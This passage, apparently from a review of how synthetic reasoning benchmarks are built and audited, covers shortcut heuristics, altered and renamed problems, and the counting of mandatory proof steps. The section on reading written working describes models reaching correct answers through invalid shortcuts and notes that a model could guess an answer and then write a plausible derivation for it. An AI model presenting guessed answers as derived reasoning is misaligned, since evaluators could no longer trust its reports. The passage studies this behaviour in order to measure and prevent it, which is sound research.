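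A harder version includes operations that move a box's contents without naming them. If we add "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 4" to the story, the key and the map are now in Box 4, but the last sentence that names either of them still mentions Box 2. On this version, the rule's accuracy falls from 82% with one operation to 54% with five or more. This is much better, but a model that scored 60% on the longest stories would be only six points above a rule that does no tracking. The builder should report the rule's score next to the model's, as they should with the score of a constant answer.

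Juran and colleagues also counted the operations that the answer depends on, by replacing each operation with "nothing happens" and checking whether the answer changed. Kim and Schuster had grouped their results by the number of operations that changed the box being asked about. That number is usually higher than the number the answer depends on, because later operations overwrite earlier ones. For example, if a cup goes into a box and later comes out, skipping the first operation leaves the final contents the same. In 94% of cases where five or more operations had changed a box, its final contents depended on fewer operations than had changed it.

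Some benchmark builders filter instances with a program that guesses the answer. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) asks models to work out the output of programming exercises from the website LeetCode for a given input by reasoning through the steps. One exercise asks for every triplet of numbers in a list that adds up to zero. When there are none, a correct search can take a very long time, but a model that gives up early and answers "no solution" gets full marks. Ding and colleagues therefore had a language model write a program for each exercise that guesses the answer by the simplest possible logic, and discarded every sample where the guess was right.

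Discarding samples in this way can create a new shortcut. Suppose an exercise has a yes/no answer and the guessing program always prints "no". The filter removes every sample whose answer is no, so always answering "yes" now scores 100%. In the triplet exercise, the filter would leave only lists that contain a triplet. Balancing the yes and no samples is safer than discarding either kind.

A filter also catches only the guesses that somebody has written down. Ding and colleagues estimated that a model needs at least 10 tokens (short chunks of text) to work through each line of code, so their Level 2 samples, which run 10,000 to 100,000 lines, should need at least 100,000 tokens. They limited QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model, to about 32,000 tokens, and it still got 20.4% of Level 2 right, along with 10.7% of Level 3, where the estimate is about a million tokens. Either the estimate is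 too high for those samples or the model used a shorter method. Either way, the correct answers aren't evidence of reasoning at the length the level is supposed to represent.

### One-hop answers to multi-hop questions

Question-answering researchers ran into this problem years earlier. A multi-hop question, such as "Which tennis player was born in the town where this novelist died?", is meant to require facts from several paragraphs. The reader should first find the town and then the player. But if the paragraphs mention only one tennis player, the reader can name that player without knowing anything about the novelist.

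In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a single-hop model and ran it on HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset. It reached an F1 score of 67 (a measure of how well the words of an answer match the correct one), comparable to the best multi-hop models of the time. People also answered over 80% of the questions without seeing all the paragraphs that the intended reasoning needs. Min and colleagues attribute these results to questions that ask for a distinctive type of thing and to redundant facts, which let a reader skip a paragraph.

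Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to prevent this by joining single-hop questions only where one relied on the answer to another, and then filtering the results strictly. A single-hop model scored 30 F1 points lower on their dataset than on existing ones. They also added unanswerable versions of the questions, which should catch a model that names the only tennis player without checking the town.

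*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports results on MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable development questions, which have two to four hops. Using only the answerable questions loses the check that the unanswerable ones provide.

### Changing a condition

Rival programs test only for procedures that somebody has thought of. The builder can also alter a problem so that its correct answer changes. If the model's answer stays the same, the model isn't solving the problem correctly, even if nobody knows what procedure it is using.

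When the builder suspects a particular rule, the best alteration changes the correct answer but not the answer the rule gives. Adding a move that doesn't name the object to the end of a Boxes story does this. If a model was right before the addition and gives the same answer afterwards, it is probably relying on the last mention of the object.

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered problems to test whether models were repeating familiar solutions. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 215 pairs of problems in Chinese, 158 of them text-only. The original in each pair is usually a well-known puzzle or school problem. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The annotators had to change as few words as possible,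 leave no ambiguity and make the problem require a completely different solution. They couldn't change only the numbers.

On the text problems, o1 fell from 86% on the originals to 30% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%. To test whether the models had taken the changes for typos and answered the question they thought the user meant, Yan and colleagues added an instruction saying that the problems were correct and that the model should follow the literal wording. This raised o1 to 41% and DeepSeek-R1 to 26% on the altered versions, so typo correction explains only part of the drop. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals from 82% to 44%, and some models became so literal that they refused to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

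The drop probably exaggerates how much the models were reciting. Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models could already solve but didn't require this of the altered versions, some of which may be harder. Another 32 of the altered text problems have no solution, and o1 got 14% of those right. Without them, o1 would still score only about 34% on the altered problems, so they aren't the main reason for its low score.

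A useful further control would be to rewrite the altered problem as an unfamiliar story with the same logic. If a model can solve that version but not the one that resembles the famous puzzle, the resemblance misleads it. The models in this study date from early 2025 or before, and stronger ones may do much better. The control is still worth running on a synthetic benchmark, because a model trained on a generator's output can learn the generator's typical problems as well as any famous puzzle.

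### Changing only the names

Mystery Blocksworld reverses this test by keeping the logic of the Blocksworld planning task and changing its words. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes two disguises, one with misleading English words and one with random strings, following an older disguised planning task by Drew McDermott. In a misleading version from *PlanBench* (2022), "Attack" means picking up a block. A model can "Attack" an object if "Province" (nothing is on top of the block), "Planet" (the block is on the table) and "Harmony" (the hand is empty) are all true. Afterwards, "Pain" (the hand is holding the block) is true.

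Juran and colleagues confirmed that the disguised problems have the same structure as the originals, including solution lengths and numbers of solutions. Yet models before o1 scored as high as 62.6% on Blocksworld and under 5% on the disguised version. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early release of o1, scored 97.8% on Blocksworld, 41.6% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. A conventional planning program solved every problem in all three versions.

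Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced progressively more of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B produced a valid plan for 67.5% of them with no names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. The total drop is only 11 problems, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the logic was identical throughout, so the drop can't be explained by the renamed problems needing more steps.

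Newer models depend much less on the names. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, some far larger than the usual test problems, and replaced every name with a random string. These are the numbers of tasks that four of the models solved:

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
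| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The strongest conventional planner in the comparison solved 234 tasks, with either kind of name.

A drop after renaming shows that a model relies on the wording, but it doesn't show that the model is recalling solutions. Someone who reasons well about blocks might still lose track of which random string means "on the table". A small drop doesn't rule out recall either, because a model may recognize the renamed problem. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never identified the other four.

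If the model relied mostly on recall, renaming should hurt more in the domains it couldn't identify. In the published counts, the model solved 7 fewer tasks after renaming both in the four domains it identified (104 to 97) and in the four it didn't (141 to 134). Recall of a familiar domain therefore doesn't seem to explain its performance on the renamed tasks. To rule out recall entirely, a benchmark builder would have to invent new rules as well as new names.

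Smaller edits can test whether a model is sensitive to clue order or irrelevant text. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports that shuffling the clues lowered the accuracy of QwQ 32B on family-relationship puzzles from 42.5% to 35.8%. Adding one irrelevant sentence lowered its accuracy on seating puzzles by about 3 points but raised it on the family puzzles by 2.7 points. The paper suggests that the extra sentence may have disrupted a brittle heuristic and forced better reasoning. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation, and if so, the drop on seating puzzles may also be due to chance. Running the original problems several times would show how much the scores vary without any edits.

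### Reading the working

A builder can also read how the model reached its answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) for 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They call a solution hacked if the answer is correct but, at an essential step, the model replaced the reasoning under test with a shortcut that experts wouldn't accept as valid. A solution isn't hacked merely because the model used a different method from the reference solution, guessed an incidental value, or tested candidates with a conclusive test.

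In two chemistry solutions, the model had to identify a metal salt from data about its mass. Both solutions tried candidates and reached the right answer, but only one established that it was right. In that solution, the model derived an equation from the data, then tried iron, checked all the conditions and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. In the other, the model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% metal by mass and stopped. It hadn't ruled out thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%) because it never calculated their figures.

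To judge solutions at scale, Ren and colleagues first had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions. The experts didn't know which model wrote each solution or what an automatic judge had decided. Ren and colleagues used 180 of the labeled solutions to develop their method and kept 120 for testing. The final judge was a majority vote of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. No model voted on its own solutions or was given the correct answers.

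The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert-written questions. These figures overstate the increase a little, because the two harder sets include solutions from weaker models that weren't tested on the easy set. With only the strongest model from each family, the rate still rises, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%. The percentages also include wrong answers, which can't be hacked under the definition. Among correct answers to the hard problems, the panel flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1).

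Ren and colleagues then tried telling models not to take shortcuts and allowing them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. The strictest instruction made the model state its planned derivation first and mark each key step as derived or guessed. The mildest stated the grading rule but allowed enumeration where that was the intended method. These are the results for three strong models on 1,008 attempts at hard problems:

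| Instruction | Correct | Correct and not flagged | Flagged | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Mildest | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

They conclude that once the shortcuts are gone, most of the score that depended on them disappears and little sound reasoning takes its place. The results for the mildest instruction fit this conclusion well. The strictest instruction also suppressed sound answers, since 3.4 of the 8.2 points of lost accuracy came from answers that the panel wouldn't have flagged. But on competition mathematics, another instruction raised the share of correct, unflagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models had been taking shortcuts on problems they could solve properly.

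### How far written reasoning can be trusted

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions. The experts called about 65% of the solutions clean, so a judge that always answered "clean" would agree with them about 65% of the time. Against that baseline, the panel's chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.30.

The panel caught 61% of the solutions that the experts called hacked and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more than it wrongly flagged, but this doesn't follow for every rate. If the same error rates held everywhere, the panel would flag too many solutions whenever fewer than about 30% were hacked. The error rates evidently vary, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. Ren and colleagues also reweighted the expert labels for an earlier judge and got higher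 estimates in all three subjects. This supports their claim of an overall undercount, but the rate for a single model could still be too high or too low.

A judge may also have to solve part of the problem to notice a shortcut. One model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and the automatic judge accepted this. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. In chemistry, where the judging models often couldn't do the necessary work, the panel detected only 44% of the hacked solutions.

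Checking each step for errors doesn't reliably identify shortcuts. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on correct solutions, it flagged about 53% of the clean ones, usually for small slips, and passed 15% of the hacked ones. A numerical search can contain no mistakes and still avoid the derivation that the problem was meant to test.

Using written reasoning to detect guesses also has a more basic limit, because a model could guess an answer and then write a plausible derivation for it. Telling models that guesses will lose marks might encourage this, so a lower flag rate could partly reflect better presentation. Written reasoning is most useful for finding possible shortcuts, which a benchmark builder can then write as programs to measure how often they work.

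### Choosing answers that are hard to guess and check

Some problems have shortcuts because their answers are much easier to check than to derive. To solve 7*x* + 12 = 3*x* + 60, a model can try whole numbers until it reaches 12 instead of doing algebra. Trying numbers won't help if the question asks for a formula for *x* in *ax* + *b* = *cx* + *d*. The grader can still check the formula automatically by comparing it with (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *c*) for several random values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

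Ren and colleagues found a pattern that fits this. Their judge flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a difficult physics benchmark whose answers are formulas, but 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They treat the difference as only suggestive, which is sensible because their judge generally flagged physics solutions less often than mathematics solutions.

Where a formula isn't suitable, the builder can ask for every solution instead of one. The model must then show that it hasn't missed any, as well as check that each candidate works. Asking how many solutions there are has a similar effect, but small counts are easy to guess. The generator can also include near misses that satisfy every condition except one, so a model that checks only some conditions will often choose wrongly. In the thallium problem, a near miss would be another salt with almost the same proportion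 of metal.

Answers that are easy to check are fine when a benchmark tests search. One LeetCode exercise asks whether a word appears along a connected path in a grid of letters. Ding and colleagues changed it to ask for the position of each letter, because a model could guess yes or no correctly by luck. The path is quick to check, but the model still has to find it. Whether guessing works depends on how many candidates there are and how many the model can try. A model that can run code may be able to test millions or write its own solver, so a problem that is hard to solve by guessing in text may be trivial for an agent with tools.

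### When a shorter route is good reasoning

It seems unfair to penalize a model for finding a shorter argument than the benchmark's builder intended. Mathematicians admire short proofs, and a student who notices that most of a question is irrelevant has understood it better than one who works through all of it.

This objection is right about some solutions that researchers have called shortcuts. In Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example, the problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as hacked because a numerical search replaced the intended derivation. But every whole number has only one prime factorization, so a match proves the answer is correct. It is hard to see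 what a better solution would look like, and their own criteria accept candidate testing when the check is conclusive.

The last-mention rule is also valid on the basic Boxes stories. Every operation there names the objects it affects, so nothing can move an object after its last mention. A model that noticed this would be reasoning well, but it would be making a mistake if it used the rule on the harder stories without checking for unnamed moves. The rule for the triplet exercise isn't valid, because failing to find a triplet in a brief search doesn't prove there isn't one. It gives the right answer only because the generator happened to produce a list without any.

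A builder can often tell the two kinds of rule apart with a solver. The builder writes the rule as a program and compares its answers with the solver's on every small problem that the task's definition allows, including ones that the generator would rarely or never produce. If any answers differ, the rule works only on certain problems. If they all match, the rule may be valid in general, and the builder can try to prove it.

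If the rule is valid, the model's correct answers should still count, but the builder can't describe them as evidence of long reasoning. To test long reasoning, the builder has to write problems that can't be solved without many steps, and count the steps that every solution requires. If the rule works only because of patterns specific to the generator, the builder should change the generator and test the models again, because a model that relies on the rule will fail on problems from other sources.

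## Counting the steps an instance requires

A generator that produces problems of a chosen length usually knows only one solution to each problem, the one it started from. Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2025), in *MathGAP*, describe how this works for arithmetic word problems. Their generator begins with the answer, such as "Sam has 19 apples", and picks a rule of inference that could lead to it. Each fact that the rule needs then becomes something to derive with another rule, and so on until the proof is as large as the user wants. The facts at which the generator stops become the text of the problem. One of their problems goes roughly like this:

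- Isabella has 17 apples, and Lucy has 10 more than that.
- John has 11, and Emily has 19.
- Lucy's lead over Sam is the same as Emily's lead over John.
- Question: How many apples does Sam have?

The planted proof takes three steps. Lucy has 17 + 10 = 27 apples, Emily has 8 more than John, and so Sam has 27 − 8 = 19. But a reader can solve the problem without working out how many apples Lucy has. She has 10 more than Isabella and 8 more than Sam, so Sam has 2 more than Isabella, which makes 19. The generator would never find this route because it has no rule for combining two comparisons. Its proof shows that three steps are enough, but showing that a solver has to take those three steps would require ruling out every other proof.

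Planting proofs still lets builders control the size of a proof and the rules it uses. RuleTaker's generator starts from random facts and rules instead, which leaves the size of the proofs to chance. To gain that control, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, had the generator for their dataset FLD build the proof itself, one randomly chosen rule at a time. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, extended this to FLD×2, which has about 50 inference rules instead of 13, proofs of up to eight steps and as many as 20 distractors per problem.

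*Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents ProverQA, a dataset that also grows each proof backwards from the goal. Its easy problems have one or two steps, its medium ones three to five and its hard ones six to nine. Qi and colleagues argue that working backwards makes every fact and rule contribute to the reasoning. That is true of the proof used to build the problem, but another proof may not need all of them.

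A length taken from a theorem prover's proof has the same weakness. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measures depth as the longest path through proofs by contradiction from the prover Vampire, but it also gives a much simpler direct proof of one goal, in 8 steps. The measure is still reasonable there because the models are asked to check the prover's proofs, but it would be misleading if they had to find a proof themselves.

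### Four measurements instead of one label

Juran and colleagues replace the single depth label with several measurements, of which these are the most useful:

- The **shallowest proof** is the one with the fewest levels. Steps that don't depend on each other can share a level, so the three-step proof about Sam's apples has only two.
- The **smallest proof** is the one with the fewest steps in total.
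- A **mandatory step** is one that occurs in every proof. A step here means a particular rule applied to particular statements to reach a particular conclusion.
- A **minimal premise set** is a group of statements from the problem that is enough to settle the answer, but wouldn't be if we removed any one of them.

Suppose a problem gives A and five implications: "if A then B", "if B then C", and so on up to "if E then F". The question is whether F follows. Modus ponens, the usual rule of inference, derives B from A and "if A then B". With this rule alone, the only proof derives B, C, D, E and F in turn, so all five steps are required.

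Now suppose we also allow a rule that chains implications, so that "if A then B" and "if B then C" give "if A then C". We can think of the six statements as standing in a row, where each step merges two neighbors into one. Getting from six statements to one always takes five merges, so every proof still has five steps. But we can start merging anywhere in the row. The number of different ways to group the merges for *n* implications is

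(2*n*)! / (*n*! (*n* + 1)!)

which is 42 for five implications. No step occurs in all 42 proofs. For example, one proof first merges all the implications into "if A then F" and applies that to A, without ever concluding B, C, D or E. Its last step doesn't occur in the ordinary proof either, which reaches F from E. The measurements therefore come apart:

| | Modus ponens only | With the chaining rule as well |
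|---|---|---|
| Minimal proofs | 1 | 42 |
| Steps in the smallest proof | 5 | 5 |
| Levels in the shallowest proof | 5 | 3 |
| Mandatory steps | 5 | 0 |
| Minimal premise sets | 1 (all six statements) | 1 (all six statements) |

So a problem with no mandatory step isn't necessarily easy. Another example is a problem with two completely separate ten-step proofs. Neither proof's steps are mandatory, but a solver still has to take ten of them. Juran and colleagues sort the problems that have no mandatory step into four groups:

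- The text already states the answer.
- One step is enough, and more than one rule can supply it.
- Several longer proofs use the same premises in different ways, as in the chain from A to F. They call these problems re-routed.
- Several different sets of premises each settle the answer, as with the two separate ten-step proofs. They call these over-determined.

Only the first two kinds are easy for an ideal solver. A builder who reports the number of mandatory steps should therefore also report the size of the smallest proof.

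### How the list of rules changes the count

Any count of steps depends on which rules of inference we allow, because the rules determine how much a single step can do. Juran and colleagues prove that adding rules can make a mandatory step avoidable but can never make an avoidable step mandatory. If a step is avoidable, at least one proof reaches the goal without it, and that proof remains valid when rules are added. A new rule may, however, allow a proof that skips a previously mandatory step. Adding rules also can't make the smallest proof larger or the shallowest proof deeper.

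A step that an audit finds avoidable therefore stays avoidable whatever rules are added to the list, but a step it finds mandatory may become avoidable. In one check, Juran and colleagues added rules that each combined two steps, and the average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7. The problems stayed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

The guarantee doesn't cover removing rules. A language model may also be unable to chain two implications in a single move, in which case it would need all five steps from A to F. This is hard to settle because nobody knows which inferences a given model makes in one move. Minimal premise sets avoid the problem because they depend only on which statements logically settle the answer. A solver can find them the same way it finds minimal unsatisfiable subsets, by adding the opposite of the answer to the problem and looking for the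 smallest groups of statements that contradict it.

### The removal test

Finding the mandatory steps doesn't require listing all the proofs:

1. Apply every rule to the premises in every possible way, and repeat until nothing new appears.
2. Pick any one proof of the goal from the result.
3. Forbid one step of that proof and work out again everything that can be derived.
4. If the goal has disappeared, the step is mandatory. If it is still there, the step is avoidable.
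5. Allow the step again and repeat the test for the next one.

Testing the steps of one proof is enough because a mandatory step occurs in every proof. A ten-step proof needs only ten tests. The procedure might never stop if the rules could build ever longer statements, so Juran and colleagues limit it to statements made from the parts of the original problem.

Finding the smallest proof and counting the alternatives takes much more computation, since the number of proofs can become very large. Their program stops at a fixed limit and marks the affected results as inexact, but the limit doesn't affect the count of mandatory steps.

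### What the audit found

Juran and colleagues ran these measurements on several published datasets. For the Blocksworld problems in PlanBench, a mandatory step is a move that every successful plan contains, and the smallest proof is the shortest plan. These are averages per problem:

| Dataset (sample) | Stated depth | Shallowest proof | Smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Problems with no mandatory step |
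|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 (300 problems) | 5 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 (400 problems) | 5 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| ZebraLogic (400 grid cells) | none | 2.79 | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |
| PlanBench Blocksworld (501 problems) | none | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 0% |

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) records every possible proof of each answer, and some questions in its deepest dataset have more than 3,000. The depth of the shallowest proof matches the question's label by definition. A more informative result is that nearly all the steps in the smallest proof are mandatory. However, between 85% and 90% of the facts in a problem are never used, and the depth-5 questions require only 42 different combinations of rule types, so the problems are less varied than these results might suggest.

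The comparison between ProofWriter and FLD×2 isn't quite equal. Juran and colleagues translated ProofWriter into facts and rules that fire when their conditions hold, whereas their rules for FLD×2 include chaining, which merges two rules into one. If readers could also merge ProofWriter's rules, many of its steps would probably become avoidable too, for the same reason as in the chain from A to F.

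Breaking the FLD×2 results down by stated depth shows two separate problems with its labels. FLD×2 counts applying a general statement to an individual as a step and the audit doesn't, so the second column leaves those steps out:

| Stated depth | Stated length, adjusted | Smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Minimal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.93 | 1.01 | 1.46 |
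| 3 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 3.17 | 1.71 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 3.56 |

Up to depth 4, the problems take about as many steps as their labels imply, although a solver has more choice of steps as depth increases. At depth 5, about half the problems have a proof shorter than the label implies. The shortest proofs at depth 5 are, on average, no longer than those at depth 4, so going from depth 4 to depth 5 seems to add very little length. However, only 24 of the sampled problems were at depth 4, and the audit left out 35% of the depth-5 problems because its rules couldn't derive their answers. Many of the omitted problems need reasoning from a temporary assumption, and they may well require longer proofs.

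The choice of rules doesn't explain the low number of mandatory steps in FLD×2. When Juran and colleagues switched to a set of FLD×2's own rules, the share of problems with no mandatory step rose only from 40% to 41% across all depths. When they also added contraposition, which turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A", the average number of mandatory steps at depth 5 fell from 2.08 to 1.37. FLD×2's many inference rules make it a more varied training set, but they also give solvers more ways to avoid any particular step.

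In ZebraLogic's puzzles, the solver fills in a grid showing who lives in which house, who owns which pet and so on. Every clue is needed to complete the grid, but most cells have no mandatory step. About a third of the cells are given or take a single step, and another third can be derived from the same clues in several ways. A model can therefore get many cells right while ignoring most of the clues, so giving credit only for a complete grid is a better test of whether it used them all. The audit covers only cells that can be filled in without trying out possibilities, which leaves out some of the harder ones.

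In Blocksworld, 84% of the moves in the shortest plan occur in every successful plan, and 53% of the problems have only one shortest plan. These problems have no depth label, but a benchmark builder could safely use the length of the shortest plan as one.

For ProverQA, Juran and colleagues examined premises instead of steps. They checked whether each problem could be solved with only some of the premises cited in its own chain of reasoning. This was possible for 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones, so the difficulty labels are least reliable for the hard problems. The percentages don't show how much shorter the reasoning becomes. A solver that can leave out one premise of a nine-step problem may still need eight steps.

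The measurement that exposes a fault in another dataset supports the design of LogicGraph, which is meant to offer problems with many different proofs. In LogicGraph's largest problems, no premise is needed by every proof.

### Building problems in which every step is needed

The simplest way to get problems with only mandatory steps is to plant proofs as usual, run the removal test and discard the problems that fail. Juran and colleagues found that this works reasonably well for short problems. About half of the problems with eight planned steps passed. With 30 planned steps, only 5% passed in propositional logic, which handles whole statements like A and B, and 15% passed in a logic with general statements such as "all artists are calm".

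Long proofs fail more often because they contain more places where a shortcut can start. If each stretch of eight steps had an independent 50% chance of being free of shortcuts, about 7% of 30-step proofs would have none, which is close to the observed share. Removing distractors can't fix these failures, since the shortcut is often inside the planned proof, as in the chain from A to F.

Filtering is still practical at this length. It took about a quarter of a second for each 30-step problem that passed, so a thousand would take under five minutes. The larger worry is that the problems that pass may be unrepresentative, and that their share keeps shrinking as proofs get longer. For many purposes, a builder could keep a 30-step problem with 27 mandatory steps and label it 27.

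Juran and colleagues instead avoid most shortcuts while the proof is being built:

1. The program starts from the goal and chooses a rule that could produce it, then chooses rules for whatever that rule needs.
2. Before each choice, it checks a list of forbidden fragments, which are short patterns of steps that always have a way around them. If a choice would complete one, the program picks another rule.
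3. When the proof is finished, the program fills in names, adds distractors and has a solver confirm the answer.
4. It runs the removal test and keeps the problem only if every planned step is mandatory.
5. If a step turns out to be avoidable, it finds the pattern responsible, confirms that this pattern always allows a shortcut, adds it to the list and tries again.

One forbidden fragment is a modus ponens that gets its fact from another modus ponens. The chaining rule can always reach the same conclusion without that pair, whatever the statements are about and whatever premises are added. The initial list for propositional logic has only six fragments, and with it the program succeeded on at least 99% of requests for proofs of 20 to 60 steps.

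The method produced the following problem, in which the task is to show that Kenji is calm:

- Either Nora is happy or Kenji is calm.
- Jonas studies law.
- If Tara drinks tea, then Grace is busy.
- Grace is not busy.
- If Jonas studies law, then, if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired.

Grace isn't busy, so Tara doesn't drink tea. Jonas studies law, so the last statement reduces to its second half: if Tara doesn't drink tea, Nora isn't happy and Bob is tired. Since Tara doesn't drink tea, Nora isn't happy and Bob is tired. In particular, Nora isn't happy, so Kenji is calm. The program's rules require all five steps.

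Those rules don't include temporary assumptions, but a reader who makes one can avoid most of the steps. Suppose that Kenji isn't calm. Then Nora is happy, so Tara must drink tea, since otherwise Nora wouldn't be happy. But then Grace is busy, which contradicts the text. This argument never concludes that Tara doesn't drink tea or that Nora isn't happy. It isn't obviously easier than the planned proof, but it shows that a claim that every step is mandatory is always relative to a particular set of rules.

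The list of rules also limits which problems the program can build. If the list includes chaining, no problem can contain a plain chain of modus ponens steps, because those steps would be avoidable. Someone who wants to test long chains like the Alice problem has to leave out the chaining rule and accept that a reader who knows the rule can take other routes. Requiring steps to be unavoidable also excludes most problems with several good solutions, although real problems often have more than one.

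Each finished problem comes with a certificate, a file that contains the proof, the list of mandatory steps and the logical question behind the answer. A program that shares no code with the generator checks every step and repeats the removal test. If the answer is "undetermined", the certificate also includes small example worlds in which all the premises hold, with the statement true in some and false in others.

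Juran and colleagues tested the checker on 540 correct certificates and then on deliberately damaged ones, such as certificates with a false claim that a step was mandatory. It accepted all the correct certificates and rejected every damaged one that was no longer valid. Readers can therefore check a difficulty label without trusting the generator, but they still have to trust the list of rules and the translation into English, because the certificate covers only the logical form of the problem.

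### Whether required steps matter for training

Juran and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from problems that force it to take every step. They made two training sets from problems with five to nine planted steps. The sets were closely matched, except that the problems in one had 2.5 mandatory steps on average and those in the other had 5.8. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to give only the answer, and repeated the experiment 14 times.

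Once the use of negation was balanced, there was no clear difference between the two sets on any of eight tests of telling "follows" from "contradicted". The largest gap was 5 points, and its margin of error included zero difference. Having several proofs instead of one also made little difference. On tests where the effect was clear, it was at most three points and not always in the same direction.

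The range of depths mattered more. A model trained only on problems with eight or more mandatory steps answered "undetermined" on about half of the FLD×2 test problems, none of which are undetermined. When it gave any other answer, it was about as accurate as the other models. Adding short problems to the training set prevented the false "undetermined" answers. The best training sets mixed depths and types of problem, and most of their advantage over ordinary planted data came from the mixture.

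The results were different when the researchers trained models to write out a proof. A model trained on problems in which every step was needed answered 63% of new problems of that kind correctly while citing enough premises to settle the answer. A model trained on ordinary planted problems did so for 30%. But the first model was tested on the type of problem it had practiced, and it had no such advantage on FLD×2, ProofWriter or ProverQA. The study also didn't test large models or reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether any of this applies to them.

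### Required steps in stories and pictures

Difficulty labels can also overstate the reasoning required in tasks outside formal logic. Researchers often test whether a model can track what people believe about each other's beliefs, with questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" They usually measure difficulty by the number of people in the chain. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this measure counts words in the question and ignores the story.

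Suppose Amy and Ben watch someone put the cake in the cupboard. Ben leaves, and Amy moves the cake to the fridge. Amy's belief about where the cake is comes from the second move, but her belief about Ben's belief comes from the first, so the question depends on two events. If Ben had stayed to watch, the second move would determine both beliefs, and a model could answer correctly just by finding the cake's last location.

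You and colleagues define the effective order of a question as the number of different events behind its layers of belief. For each layer, they find the latest event that determines what the people up to that point believe, and then they count the distinct events. They applied this to the hardest level of three existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Layers of belief | Average effective order | Questions in which every layer has its own event |
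|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

In Hi-ToM, just over half of the missing layers came from people learning something from the same event. Another third came from stories in which one person saw more than another but the object hadn't moved in between. The rest came from sentences that reported several layers of belief at once. In 85% of the four-layer questions, the answer matched either the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

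They then wrote a benchmark, HopToM, by planning the events before the stories, so that each layer of its 1,000 main questions depends on a different event. When they had to answer directly, four leading models averaged 73.5% on one-layer questions and 20.0% on four-layer ones. With extended reasoning, the four-layer average was 60.5%, so much of the difficulty seems to come from answering without working through the story.

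Effective order is a weaker guarantee than a count of mandatory steps, because it is calculated from one fixed way of working out each belief, without checking for others. You et al. acknowledge that it doesn't establish the least work a reader needs to do. HopToM may also have its own shortcut. Each deeper layer of its main questions depends on an earlier event in the story, so the answer to a five-layer question tends to be one of the earliest locations. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both did slightly better on five layers than on four, possibly by naming an early location.

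The idea of measuring how much of a question matters goes back at least to *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders with generated questions about them. Each question is also represented as a small program. For example, "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" becomes operations that find the cylinder, find everything behind it, keep the cube and report its color. A question's size is the number of operations in its program.

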